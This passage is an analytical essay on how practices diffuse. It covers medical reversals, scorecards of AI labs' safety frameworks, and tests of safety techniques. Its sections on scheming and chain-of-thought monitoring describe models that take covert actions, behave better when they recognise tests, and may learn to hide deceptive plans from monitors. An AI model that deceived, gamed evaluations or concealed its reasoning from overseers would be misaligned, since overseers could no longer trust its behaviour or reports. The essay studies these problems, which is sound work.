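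*A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. HospiMedica's *Reversal of Established Medical Practice Common* reports that 363 of these articles tested an existing standard of care. Of those, 146 (40 percent) contradicted the practice, 138 (38 percent) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive.

Several members of the same team then searched more widely. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) examined 3,017 trials and found 396 reversals. That is 13 percent of the trials, but many of the trials tested new treatments, which can't be reversed because doctors haven't adopted them yet. Reversals made up about 24 percent of the roughly 1,644 trials of established practices.

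Some of these practices had spread very widely. In the 1970s, American hospitals began using the pulmonary artery catheter, a tube that doctors thread through the heart to measure blood pressure there, and it became common for patients with heart failure. In a 2005 trial, patients who had the catheter spent no more days alive and out of hospital than those who did not, and they had almost twice as many adverse events. A diffusion study in the 1980s would have counted the catheter as a success. Stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs, but in a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10 percent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 percent of those who didn't.

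Neither 40 percent nor 24 percent can be taken as the share of all medical practice that is useless, because trials are expensive and researchers have more reason to run them on practices they doubt. Nobody runs a trial to check that surgeons should stop heavy bleeding. Journal editors may also prefer to publish surprising failures over confirmations. The rate also varies with the sample. *The frequency of medical reversals* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13 percent, in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

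Not all of the reversed practices had spread widely, either. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they found evidence of its use outside a trial. They also checked each reversal against systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. The reviews confirmed 53 percent of the reversals and were inconclusive about 28 percent, and the rest had no review. Counting only the confirmed cases still leaves 209 practices that doctors used but that did not work as hoped.

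### Tight blood-sugar control

Patients in intensive care often develop high blood sugar, which doctors can lower with insulin. In 2001, researchers in Leuven, Belgium, reported that fewer surgical patients died when staff kept their blood sugar within a low, narrow range. NEJM Journal Watch describes what followed. Critical care organisations pushed hard for early adoption of this tight control, for medical as well as surgical patients. In 2006, the Leuven team reported that it could not repeat the result in its own medical unit. In 2009, a much larger trial called NICE-SUGAR found that tight control increased both deaths and cases of dangerously low blood sugar.

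NICE-SUGAR had 6,104 patients, according to Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR*, and guidelines now recommend a much higher upper limit for blood sugar. But hospitals took up tight control faster than they dropped it. *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined blood sugar before and after the trials, using data on more than 300,000 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Control gradually tightened after the Leuven trial and changed little after NICE-SUGAR, according to a summary in the American College of Physicians' *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015).

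2 Minute Medicine's *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence-based literature* notes that Niven and colleagues used patients' blood-sugar readings as a stand-in for the insulin they received. About 17 percent of patients already had tight control before either trial came out, so some of them probably had readings in that range without any policy of keeping them there. The data are therefore better evidence that practice changed little overall than of how many doctors deliberately followed the old advice.

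American practice persisted despite public evidence against it. One published result should be enough to break an information cascade, and NICE-SUGAR was a large published trial. Cascades may help explain how some practices catch on, but something else must have kept this one going. Hospitals had written protocols and trained nurses to follow them, and abandoning these may have taken more effort than carrying on. The Gray Sheet's *Debate On Glucose Control Continues As NICE-SUGAR Results Come In* reported that some experts also warned against changing practice until further analyses were available. That caution was reasonable after a single trial, but it would have been equally reasonable in 2001.

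Doctors first adopted tight control on the evidence of a published trial, so they weren't merely imitating each other either. This was close to efficient choice, though the evidence turned out to be misleading, and the professional organisations added outside influence. The case shows that a harmful practice can spread among educated people who are trying to save lives, but not that they were following a fad.

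*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, by contrast, found that none of the 49 intensive care units it covered had used intensive insulin therapy before or after NICE-SUGAR. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* followed 1,150 admissions for septic shock at Guy's and St. Thomas', a London hospital group, from 2005 to 2013, and found that doctors did cut back on treatments after unfavourable results. They gave fewer steroids after one trial's results were unfavourable to steroids. They also stopped using activated protein C after another trial, though the drug was withdrawn from sale at about the same time, which left them little choice. Average blood sugar, however, was already rising before the NICE-SUGAR results came out.

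A 2008 diffusion study would have counted the Australian and New Zealand units as laggards or resisters, and a researcher might have asked what was wrong with them. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* is by a doctor who had long complained that American medicine takes 5 to 15 years to adopt well-supported practices. He reconsidered, and concluded that the delay had one virtue, giving the research time to mature. He was particularly worried about official quality measures, which grade hospitals on whether they follow a practice. A measure based on a mistake can do great harm because it penalises the hospitals that were right.

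### When copying works

It can still make sense for organisations to copy each other. A hospital can't run its own trial of every treatment, and a company that tested everything itself would spend a lot of money learning what its neighbours already know. In the example of the six labs, the later ones choose correctly about 75 percent of the time by copying, compared with 70 percent if they relied on their own tests. They could also save the cost of testing, since they will ignore the result anyway. But the labs that copy add nothing to what is known, which leaves everyone who comes afterwards worse off.

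Sometimes copying also makes a practice better. O'Neill, Pouder and Buchholtz (1998), in *Patterns in the Diffusion of Strategies Across Organizations*, note that the returns from some innovations rise as more organisations adopt them. With a shared communication standard, for example, each new user gives the others someone else to talk to.

O'Neill and colleagues are more concerned with strategies such as mergers and mass layoffs, which help some companies and hurt many others. In their account, the first companies to adopt a strategy often have a problem that it suits. News of their success then reaches companies in different circumstances, whose managers copy the strategy without noticing the difference. The push to extend tight blood-sugar control from surgical to medical patients looks like this kind of mistake, although the harm in NICE-SUGAR suggests that the original finding may not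 have been reliable either. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that an average can mislead when a strategy works for some adopters and not for others. If ten companies each gain $5 million from a strategy and ten others each lose $5 million, the average effect is zero, which doesn't help any of them decide whether to adopt it.

The Iowa farmers copied their neighbours, but they tested hybrid corn on part of their land first. If the seed had been bad, a farmer would have lost part of one harvest, and his neighbours could have seen the result from the road.

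## Do studies of AI labs assume that more safety practices are better?

A scorecard of AI labs has to assume that some safety practices are worth having. That is reasonable when there is good evidence for a practice, as there is for requiring soap in a restaurant kitchen. But the evidence for many AI safety practices is much thinner, so a lab with a high score may be safer or may just have more practices.

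In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They published enough of their method for a reader to see where assuming that more safety practices are better would matter.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues compared each framework with 65 criteria they drew from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: risk identification (which dangers a company looks for), risk analysis (how much risk it will accept and how it will measure it), risk treatment (its safeguards), and risk governance (who makes the decisions and who checks them).

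On each criterion, a company could get anything from 0 percent, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100 percent for an exemplary treatment of it. The researchers then weighted the marks by how important they thought each criterion was. Anthropic came top with 34 percent, OpenAI got 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. (These scores predate the new framework that Anthropic released in February 2026.)

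The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best-scoring commitment any company had made on each criterion. It was 54 percent, three times the median.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
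| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The imaginary company would have a management risk committee like G42's, an executive risk officer like Anthropic's, an advisory group like OpenAI's and safety drills like NVIDIA's. At least one company has written down each of these commitments, but no company has tried them all, so the ceiling doesn't show that they would work well together. Several committees watching the same decision might each leave the hard questions to the others.

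Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a practice may work at one company but not at another. They also found that 16 of the 65 best marks went to companies outside the five they regard as leading in model capabilities. They suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The researchers had some ties to what they were measuring. Three of the six had helped write the risk management scheme that supplied the study's criteria, and SaferAI had contributed to G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclosed the work for G42 and published their reasons for every mark so that readers could disagree.

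### Presence and quality

Stelling and colleagues explain in their limitations section that they score whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company can get a good mark for defining the level of dangerous capability at which it will act, even if it sets that level too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It can also get a good mark for promising an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems. The scores also measure what companies have written, which may be better or worse than what they do.

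Three of the criteria directly require proof or evidence that a company's safeguards are good enough to meet its own thresholds. Multiplying out the published weights gives these three 5 percent of the total score. Adding the criteria on justifying thresholds and on monitoring whether safeguards keep working raises the share to only about 13 percent.

The companies got low marks for showing that their safeguards were sufficient. None scored more than 25 percent on misuse. Amazon scored highest on security, with 50 percent, because it uses formal methods (mathematical checks on a system's design) to verify some of its measures. If companies cannot yet show that their safeguards are sufficient, a high mark elsewhere on the scorecard for describing them in detail is weak evidence of safety.

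Many of the study's conclusions do not depend on whether the practices work. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to check whether it has kept its commitments. This vagueness also matters legally, because California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling also depends only on what the documents say, and it shows that most companies have promised much less than some of their peers.

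Stelling and colleagues write that closing this gap could make AI substantially safer. They openly state the assumption behind this claim, "Assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but a reader who sees only the ranking will not see this assumption.

Stelling and colleagues also suggest that governance may have an "adoption problem", because good practices exist but few companies use them, while risk analysis may have an "innovation problem", because good practices may not exist yet. The first diagnosis assumes that the committees and auditors that banks and nuclear plants have long used would make AI labs safer too. This is plausible, since an independent check on commercial pressure could help whatever the company makes. But they also argue that AI differs from older industries, which improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. The more AI differs, the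 harder it is to know which of those practices would work in AI labs.

The scoring rightly leaves some room for companies to reject a practice for good reasons. One criterion, worth 5 percent of the total, rewards a company for justifying its decision not to track a particular danger. Cohere wrote that it had left out nuclear risks and the risk of models replicating themselves because research on their likelihood was still immature. It scored 10 percent on this criterion, which calls for support from the scientific literature, outside experts or the company's own published analysis. Cohere may have been wrong to leave these risks out, but a low score for its explanation doesn't establish that it was, or that the company is to blame.

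A lab's ranking can depend as much on what is counted as on what the lab does. Meta beat Google DeepMind by 21 percent to 20 in the SaferAI ranking, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. AI Lab Watch covers a wider range of safety work, while SaferAI looked only at frameworks and gave lower marks for phrases such as "if deemed necessary". If SaferAI had counted only risk treatment, DeepMind would have beaten Meta by 27 percent to 20. A lab's rank is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous it is, unless the reader has independent reasons to accept the weights.

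### Safetywashing

Testing models for safety, rather than looking at what their makers have promised, may not avoid the problem. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned in *Safetywashing* that many safety tests largely measure a model's general capability. A company could then train a bigger model, watch its safety scores rise, and present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

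They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put each test on the same scale and looked for the weighted combination of tests that best captured the differences between models, a standard method called principal component analysis. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as a measure of general capability:

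capability score of a model = (weight of test 1 × score on test 1) + (weight of test 2 × score on test 2) + …

They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the rankings were identical, and a correlation of zero would mean they had no consistent relationship.

Results on two popular alignment tests, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated strongly with general capability. In practice, both tests measure how much people like a model's answers. The correlation was 62 percent for Chatbot Arena and 79 percent for MT-Bench, which was higher than the average correlation of 67 percent among the tests of general ability themselves. The computing power used to train a model predicted its results on the two alignment tests about equally well.

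A safety improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. As Ren and colleagues point out, a more capable model may well cause fewer accidents, although it could also do more harm if someone misused it. But a high correlation does mean that the improvement would probably have come without any work on safety. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

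The study compared different models, so it could not show what any particular safety technique contributed. Ren and colleagues asked the designers of new safety tests to report how closely the test results correlate with general capability. To judge a technique, researchers also need to compare the same model with and without it, or compare the technique with a simpler one that does the same job. Researchers have since made such comparisons for some prominent techniques, and the results are much more mixed than a scorecard would suggest.

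### Sparse autoencoders

An AI model computes with long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites those numbers as a short list of active "features". Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable idea, such as violence or a question. If the method worked well enough, they might be able to see a model planning to deceive someone.

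Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's test of using them to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. The test included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

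The researchers compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. They trained both on about 4,000 examples and tested them on about 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, the linear probe would score the harmful one higher about 99.9 percent of the time.

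A detector that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not properly sort even the training examples. One that used about twenty features could sort the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new ones. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

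The autoencoders also helped the researchers discover that all the questions in the training data were harmless, so a detector could have done well just by looking for question marks. The team corrected this and similar flaws, which probably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison a little unfair to the autoencoders. But a separate study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws.

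DeepMind's team decided to deprioritize fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues said the harmful-request test alone would not have changed their minds, but other researchers had reported failures on other tasks. They thought the field had probably invested too much in the method, but they did not claim it was useless. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) mentions the decision while arguing much more broadly that the attempt to reverse-engineer AI models has failed.

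Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, interpreted the test differently. He argued that the failure was more a sign that interpretability was unnecessary for this task than a specific fault of sparse autoencoders, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better detector than a linear probe. The DeepMind side replied that a tool valued for its usefulness ought to do well on tasks that people care about. Both agreed that autoencoders could still suggest ideas about why a model behaves as it does, although Marks noted that an ordinary search of the training data had also done well in one auditing exercise, where researchers look for a model's hidden problem.

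As of 2026, researchers still disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on an artificial example with known features and found that they recovered only 9 percent of those features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts an earlier study that found autoencoders worse than simple methods at steering a model's output, and concludes that autoencoders can do better than those methods. The results may depend on the task and on how well researchers build both the autoencoder and the method they compare it with.

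A scorecard that gave labs credit for research on sparse autoencoders would have lowered DeepMind's score in 2025, even though the team had changed course in response to its own tests of the technique. The team now prefers methods that it can check on concrete tasks. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's study of a Claude model that could recognise when it was being tested. In that study, a simple way of adjusting the model's internal numbers worked better than complex ones.

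### Training against scheming

Training a model not to scheme is particularly difficult when the model recognises tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which led the testing, measured a narrower behaviour they called covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

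OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of rules before acting. The rules forbid covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and refuse tasks it can't do honestly. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments, which different people had built so that they would not resemble the training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
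|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions became about thirty times rarer, while deception in ordinary conversations fell by only about half. OpenAI warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because it measured them differently. It also does not fully understand why deception fell so much less. One possible reason is that the models recognised the artificial tests and behaved better in them.

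To check whether this could happen, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being in a test and rarer when they added such thoughts. The training had also made the models more likely to recognise tests, and so had ordinary training to make them more capable.

As an extreme example, suppose that a model takes covert action in 13 percent of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises no tests at first and training teaches it to recognise 97 percent of them, the measured rate will fall from 13 percent to about 0.4, even though the model is just as deceptive as before when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. The headline figure would look the same if training had made the model less deceptive. The true explanation is unlikely to be this simple, since deception also fell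 in the more realistic conversations.

OpenAI itself says that training may remove scheming or may teach a model to conceal it better, and that the two outcomes look alike from outside. The usual way to fix a fault in a model is to keep training until the fault stops appearing, which doesn't help if the model can hide the fault. OpenAI expects more capable models to recognise tests more often, and its figures are for models older than GPT-5. A lab deciding in 2026 whether to use the method would need to run new tests on its current models, and would face the same doubt about how to interpret the results.

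This case is less discouraging than that of sparse autoencoders, because the training clearly changed the models' behaviour, and some of the change carried over to realistic conversations. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain in a situation where deception would help the model and it saw no sign of a test. A scorecard could record that a lab trains its models against scheming, but that entry wouldn't show whether the training had made the models more honest or more careful about getting caught.

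### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. A lab can check this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, for warning signs, such as a plan to cheat, before the model acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its many co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which shows unusually broad interest in the idea among competing companies.

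The opportunity is fragile because models may not keep reasoning in language that people can understand. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a lab could lose it by changing how it rewards a model during training, or by adopting a design in which the model reasons in numbers instead of words. The paper proposes regularly measuring whether the reasoning is legible and whether it covers the steps needed to reach the answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that labs must also find out what harm a model could do without writing its reasoning down. If a model could plan something dangerous that way, a harmless written record would prove little.

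The technique's value can therefore change while the lab's use of it stays the same. A lab might check every line of one model's reasoning and find the checks informative, then run the same checks on the next model and learn much less. A study that counts adopters would count the lab both times. A claim that the technique works in 2026 has to specify the model and how its developer trained it.

One safety practice can also undermine another, as can happen when a lab monitors a model's written reasoning. Suppose a lab finds a model writing about how to deceive its users and trains it to stop writing such things. The model may become more honest, or it may go on deceiving people and leave the plan out of its written reasoning. OpenAI says that monitoring the reasoning works only if training puts no pressure on what the model writes there. Its results on scheming depended on being able to read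 and trust that reasoning. A scorecard that gave one point for monitoring a model's reasoning and another for training signs of bad intent out of it could give its highest score to a lab whose training had made its monitoring useless.

### The cost of waiting

Labs shouldn't necessarily wait for proof that a technique works before adopting it. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why waiting could be dangerous. Some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from the first accident. Models may become dangerous before safeguards are ready, and may hide their capabilities from testers. Competition also gives companies a reason to put speed first, so they can use a demand for more evidence as an excuse for doing nothing.

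When a safety technique's value is uncertain, a lab may fail to adopt one that works or adopt one that is useless. The pro-innovation bias draws researchers' attention to the first mistake, while critics of the bias tend to notice the second.

| | The technique works | The technique does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab adopts it** | The lab prevents some harm and pays the running costs. | **Mistake: adopting a useless technique.** This is worse when the technique is expensive, replaces something better, is hard to drop, or persuades the lab to release a model it would otherwise have held back. |
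| **The lab rejects it** | **Mistake: rejecting a useful technique.** This is worse when the harm is severe or irreversible, no other safeguard would prevent it, and the technique is cheap and easy to drop. | The lab saves the money and can spend it on something else. |

False reassurance makes the biggest difference to whether adoption is worthwhile. Suppose a technique costs a lab $10 million a year and would prevent an average of $200 million of harm a year if it worked. If it has no other effects, the lab should adopt it when the chance that it works is above 5 percent. But suppose the lab would relax its other precautions after adopting it, causing an extra $100 million of harm a year if the technique is useless. The chance that it works would then have to be above about 37 percent.

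The same figures show when waiting for a test is worthwhile. Suppose the technique has an even chance of working, and a year-long test would show whether it does.

| | No false reassurance | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit per year if the lab adopts without testing | $90 million | $40 million |
| Expected benefit per year once the lab knows the answer | $95 million | $95 million |
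| Time after the test for a year's delay to pay for itself | 18 years | about 9 months |

If the technique could give false reassurance, it is worth waiting a year to test it. Otherwise the lab should adopt it at once, because the most it can lose is the running cost. The lab can often avoid this choice by adopting the technique during the test and keeping its other precautions until it has the result. The figures are invented, and the calculation doesn't apply to a catastrophe that nobody could recover from, since no later savings would make up for a year without protection. It also assumes that a test can show whether the technique works, which may not be true for scheming.

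On this reasoning, a lab needs much less evidence to adopt a linear probe than to rely on training against scheming. A probe takes little compute, DeepMind's team expects it to be useful for routine monitoring, and a lab can add one while keeping all its other safeguards. Training against scheming may well be worth doing too, but if it has only taught a model to behave well in tests, the lab can no longer trust the tests it would use to justify a release.

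A lab's decision to adopt a technique can also be reasonable without being good evidence that the technique works. A seventh lab could sensibly copy the six in the earlier example, with or without the false reassurance, but an eighth lab would learn nothing new from that decision.

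## What counts as adoption when labs alter, drop or only announce a practice?

A researcher who counts adopters must decide what adoption means. This was easy for hybrid corn, because a farmer either planted the seed or didn't, but it is harder for a safety practice. A lab may alter the practice, publish it but do little more, or drop it after a year or two, and a simple count could include the lab in all three cases.

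### Fixed innovations and final decisions

Early diffusion researchers overlooked re-invention and discontinuance partly because they had little reason to look for either when studying hybrid corn. Farmers couldn't breed their own versions, and although they could stop buying the seed in any year, it was so profitable that they had little cause to. The year a farmer first planted it was therefore a fairly complete record of his decision.

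The date of first adoption was also convenient because a researcher could get it in a single interview, compare it across farmers and add up the answers to draw an S-curve. Ryan and Gross's yearly figures for each farmer's planting could have revealed partial use and later cutbacks, but later researchers often recorded less detail. Downs and Mohr found in 1976 that the most common measure of innovation was the date of first adoption, followed by whether an organisation had adopted at all.

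Neither measure can show that a lab has dropped a technique. If ten labs adopt a technique and four later drop it, the running total of adopters stays at ten, although only six labs still use the technique.

Re-invention also raises the problem of how much an adopter can change a practice before it becomes another practice. Adopters change management methods far more than they change seeds. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) cite a 1998 study in which Mark Zbaracki compared the rhetoric of total quality management with the reality and found that organisations had adapted the method to their own circumstances.

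### Hospitals that adapted and hospitals that copied

Total quality management is a set of methods for reducing errors and improving an organisation's work. *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used surveys and archival records from more than 2,700 American hospitals to study what hospitals did when they adopted it. Its main measure was conformity, or how closely a hospital's quality practices matched the usual pattern among adopters.

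Early adopters tended to customise the programme to make their hospitals more efficient. Later adopters tended to take the standard form, which gained them legitimacy, or acceptance by outsiders as a properly run hospital. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Customization or conformity?*, the researchers had predicted that conformity would go with more legitimacy and less efficiency. They also expected that having partners that had already adopted the programme would lead early adopters to customise more and late adopters to conform more. AcaWiki reports strong support for the theory.

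Scoring hospitals on how closely they followed the standard programme would therefore have given the highest marks to those that gained least in efficiency. The study can't rule out that early adopters were better run or had clearer problems to solve. But it gives researchers a good reason not to mark an organisation down just for departing from a standard programme.

AI labs may have worse reasons than hospitals for altering a practice. A hospital that tailors its quality programme keeps much of the gain in efficiency, whereas a lab may tailor a safety framework by removing the part it finds most burdensome, even if that part does the most to protect outsiders. Researchers need to look at what the lab changed before deciding whether it adapted or diluted the practice.

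### Pay plans that companies never used

Symbolic adoption means announcing a practice and barely using it. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied it in 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. These plans reward a chief executive with shares or cash if the company meets performance goals over several years. Shareholders wanted executives' pay to depend on results, and executives generally preferred less risk. A board could satisfy both by adopting a plan and then granting little or nothing under it.

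Many companies did this, and it was more common where the chief executive was powerful and where the company had been doing badly. Early adopters were more likely to actually use their plans, while later ones seemed more interested in looking respectable.

Westphal and Zajac (1998) separated the two groups in a follow-up study of 408 companies, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*. They searched proxy statements, the documents that companies send to shareholders before a vote, for new plans adopted between 1985 and 1991. They classed an adoption as substantive if the company announced grants under the plan and as symbolic if it announced none. They also checked the following years, because a company might have planned to make grants later. Every company that made grants had announced them when it adopted the plan.

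The division is still rather coarse. Grants ranged from 2 to 93 percent of the executive's total pay, so the substantive group included some companies that barely used their plans.

Their results suggest that investors responded well to new plans even when companies never used them, and that these symbolic plans helped to prevent two more substantial reforms, appointing more outside directors and no longer letting the chief executive chair the board. If the same thing happens in AI, a framework that a lab ignores could do harm by weakening the pressure for something better. California, New York and the European Union have all introduced rules that require large developers to have such frameworks, which is some evidence against this. But a legal duty to publish a framework may change what labs publish more than how they behave.

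Companies treated share buybacks similarly. A company can announce that it will buy back its own shares without saying when, and then buy few or none. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, found that companies were more likely to leave a buyback plan unused when executives had power over the board and when they knew from experience or outside contacts that they could.

The same two researchers ran all three studies, and executive pay differs greatly from AI safety. The researchers could also use companies' mandatory reports of their grants, whereas no comparable public record shows whether a lab ran every test it promised.

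### How many labs have adopted a safety framework?

METR proposed in 2023 that a company should name a dangerous capability, decide what safeguards a model with that capability would need, and agree to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Companies have since changed this template a good deal. In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements, including capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company says it will need stronger safeguards.

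METR lists the companies whose frameworks contain each element, so it is possible to see how many meet a stricter definition of adoption.

| What counts as adopting a safety framework | Labs |
|---|---|
| Publishing one | 12 |
| Publishing one with capability thresholds | 9 |
| Publishing one with conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Publishing one with both | 7 |
| Publishing one with thresholds and conditions for halting both development and release | 6 |
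| Publishing one with all nine of METR's elements | 6 |

The six companies in the last two rows are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Of the twenty companies that have promised to publish a framework, 60 percent count as adopters by the loosest definition and 30 percent by the strictest.

A single element can also vary a great deal between frameworks. Meta, xAI and Magic all count as having thresholds. Meta writes that it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI lists thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Magic called its capability levels illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests before releasing its most advanced coding models.

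The companies' frameworks also cover different dangers. Six address the risk that AI might automate AI research, while Cohere's is mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Those may be sensible priorities for a company whose models are too weak to help anyone build a weapon, but Cohere and Google DeepMind haven't adopted the same practice in any useful sense.

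### Anthropic's pledge to pause

METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Less than three months later, Anthropic replaced that version and dropped a pledge that many people had considered the policy's most important part.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes it as the first framework of its kind. Anthropic set out capability levels and the safeguards that each would require, which it called AI Safety Levels. It wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic later described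 the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's policy always let the company loosen its restrictions under some conditions. At first, it could do so only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival heading for imminent catastrophe. Under the second version, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle, although many people thought the pledge was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

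Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable. It split its safeguards into those it would maintain whatever its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry. Preventing governments from stealing model weights became one of the industry recommendations. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in force, and it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. It also began publishing a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

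Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also said that one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

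These reasons rest on Anthropic's belief that if it paused while its rivals continued, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and had helped METR develop the original idea, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, mainly to correct design flaws. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years. He also thought the prospect of such a severe penalty was distorting the company's assessment of risk. Williams and Freund explain that a company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so could force a pause.

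Karnofsky said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had hoped such policies would push companies to improve their safeguards, give lawmakers something to build on, and help people agree about the risks.

Many critics remembered the policy differently. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what. Another objection was that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes.

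Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit pledge would have hurt its reputation more than publishing an unfavourable report. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. They still came to see the policy more favourably after studying it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that breaking them openly showed more integrity than breaking them silently later.

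If METR repeated its comparison with Anthropic's new policy and changed nothing else, the number of labs with conditions for halting development might fall from eight to seven, and the number with all nine elements from six to five. But Anthropic says it will adopt stronger safeguards if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead, so METR would have to decide whether such a conditional promise still counts.

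### A coding scheme

Researchers could avoid forcing these decisions into a single yes or no by recording six things separately for each practice.

| Entry | What the researcher records | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
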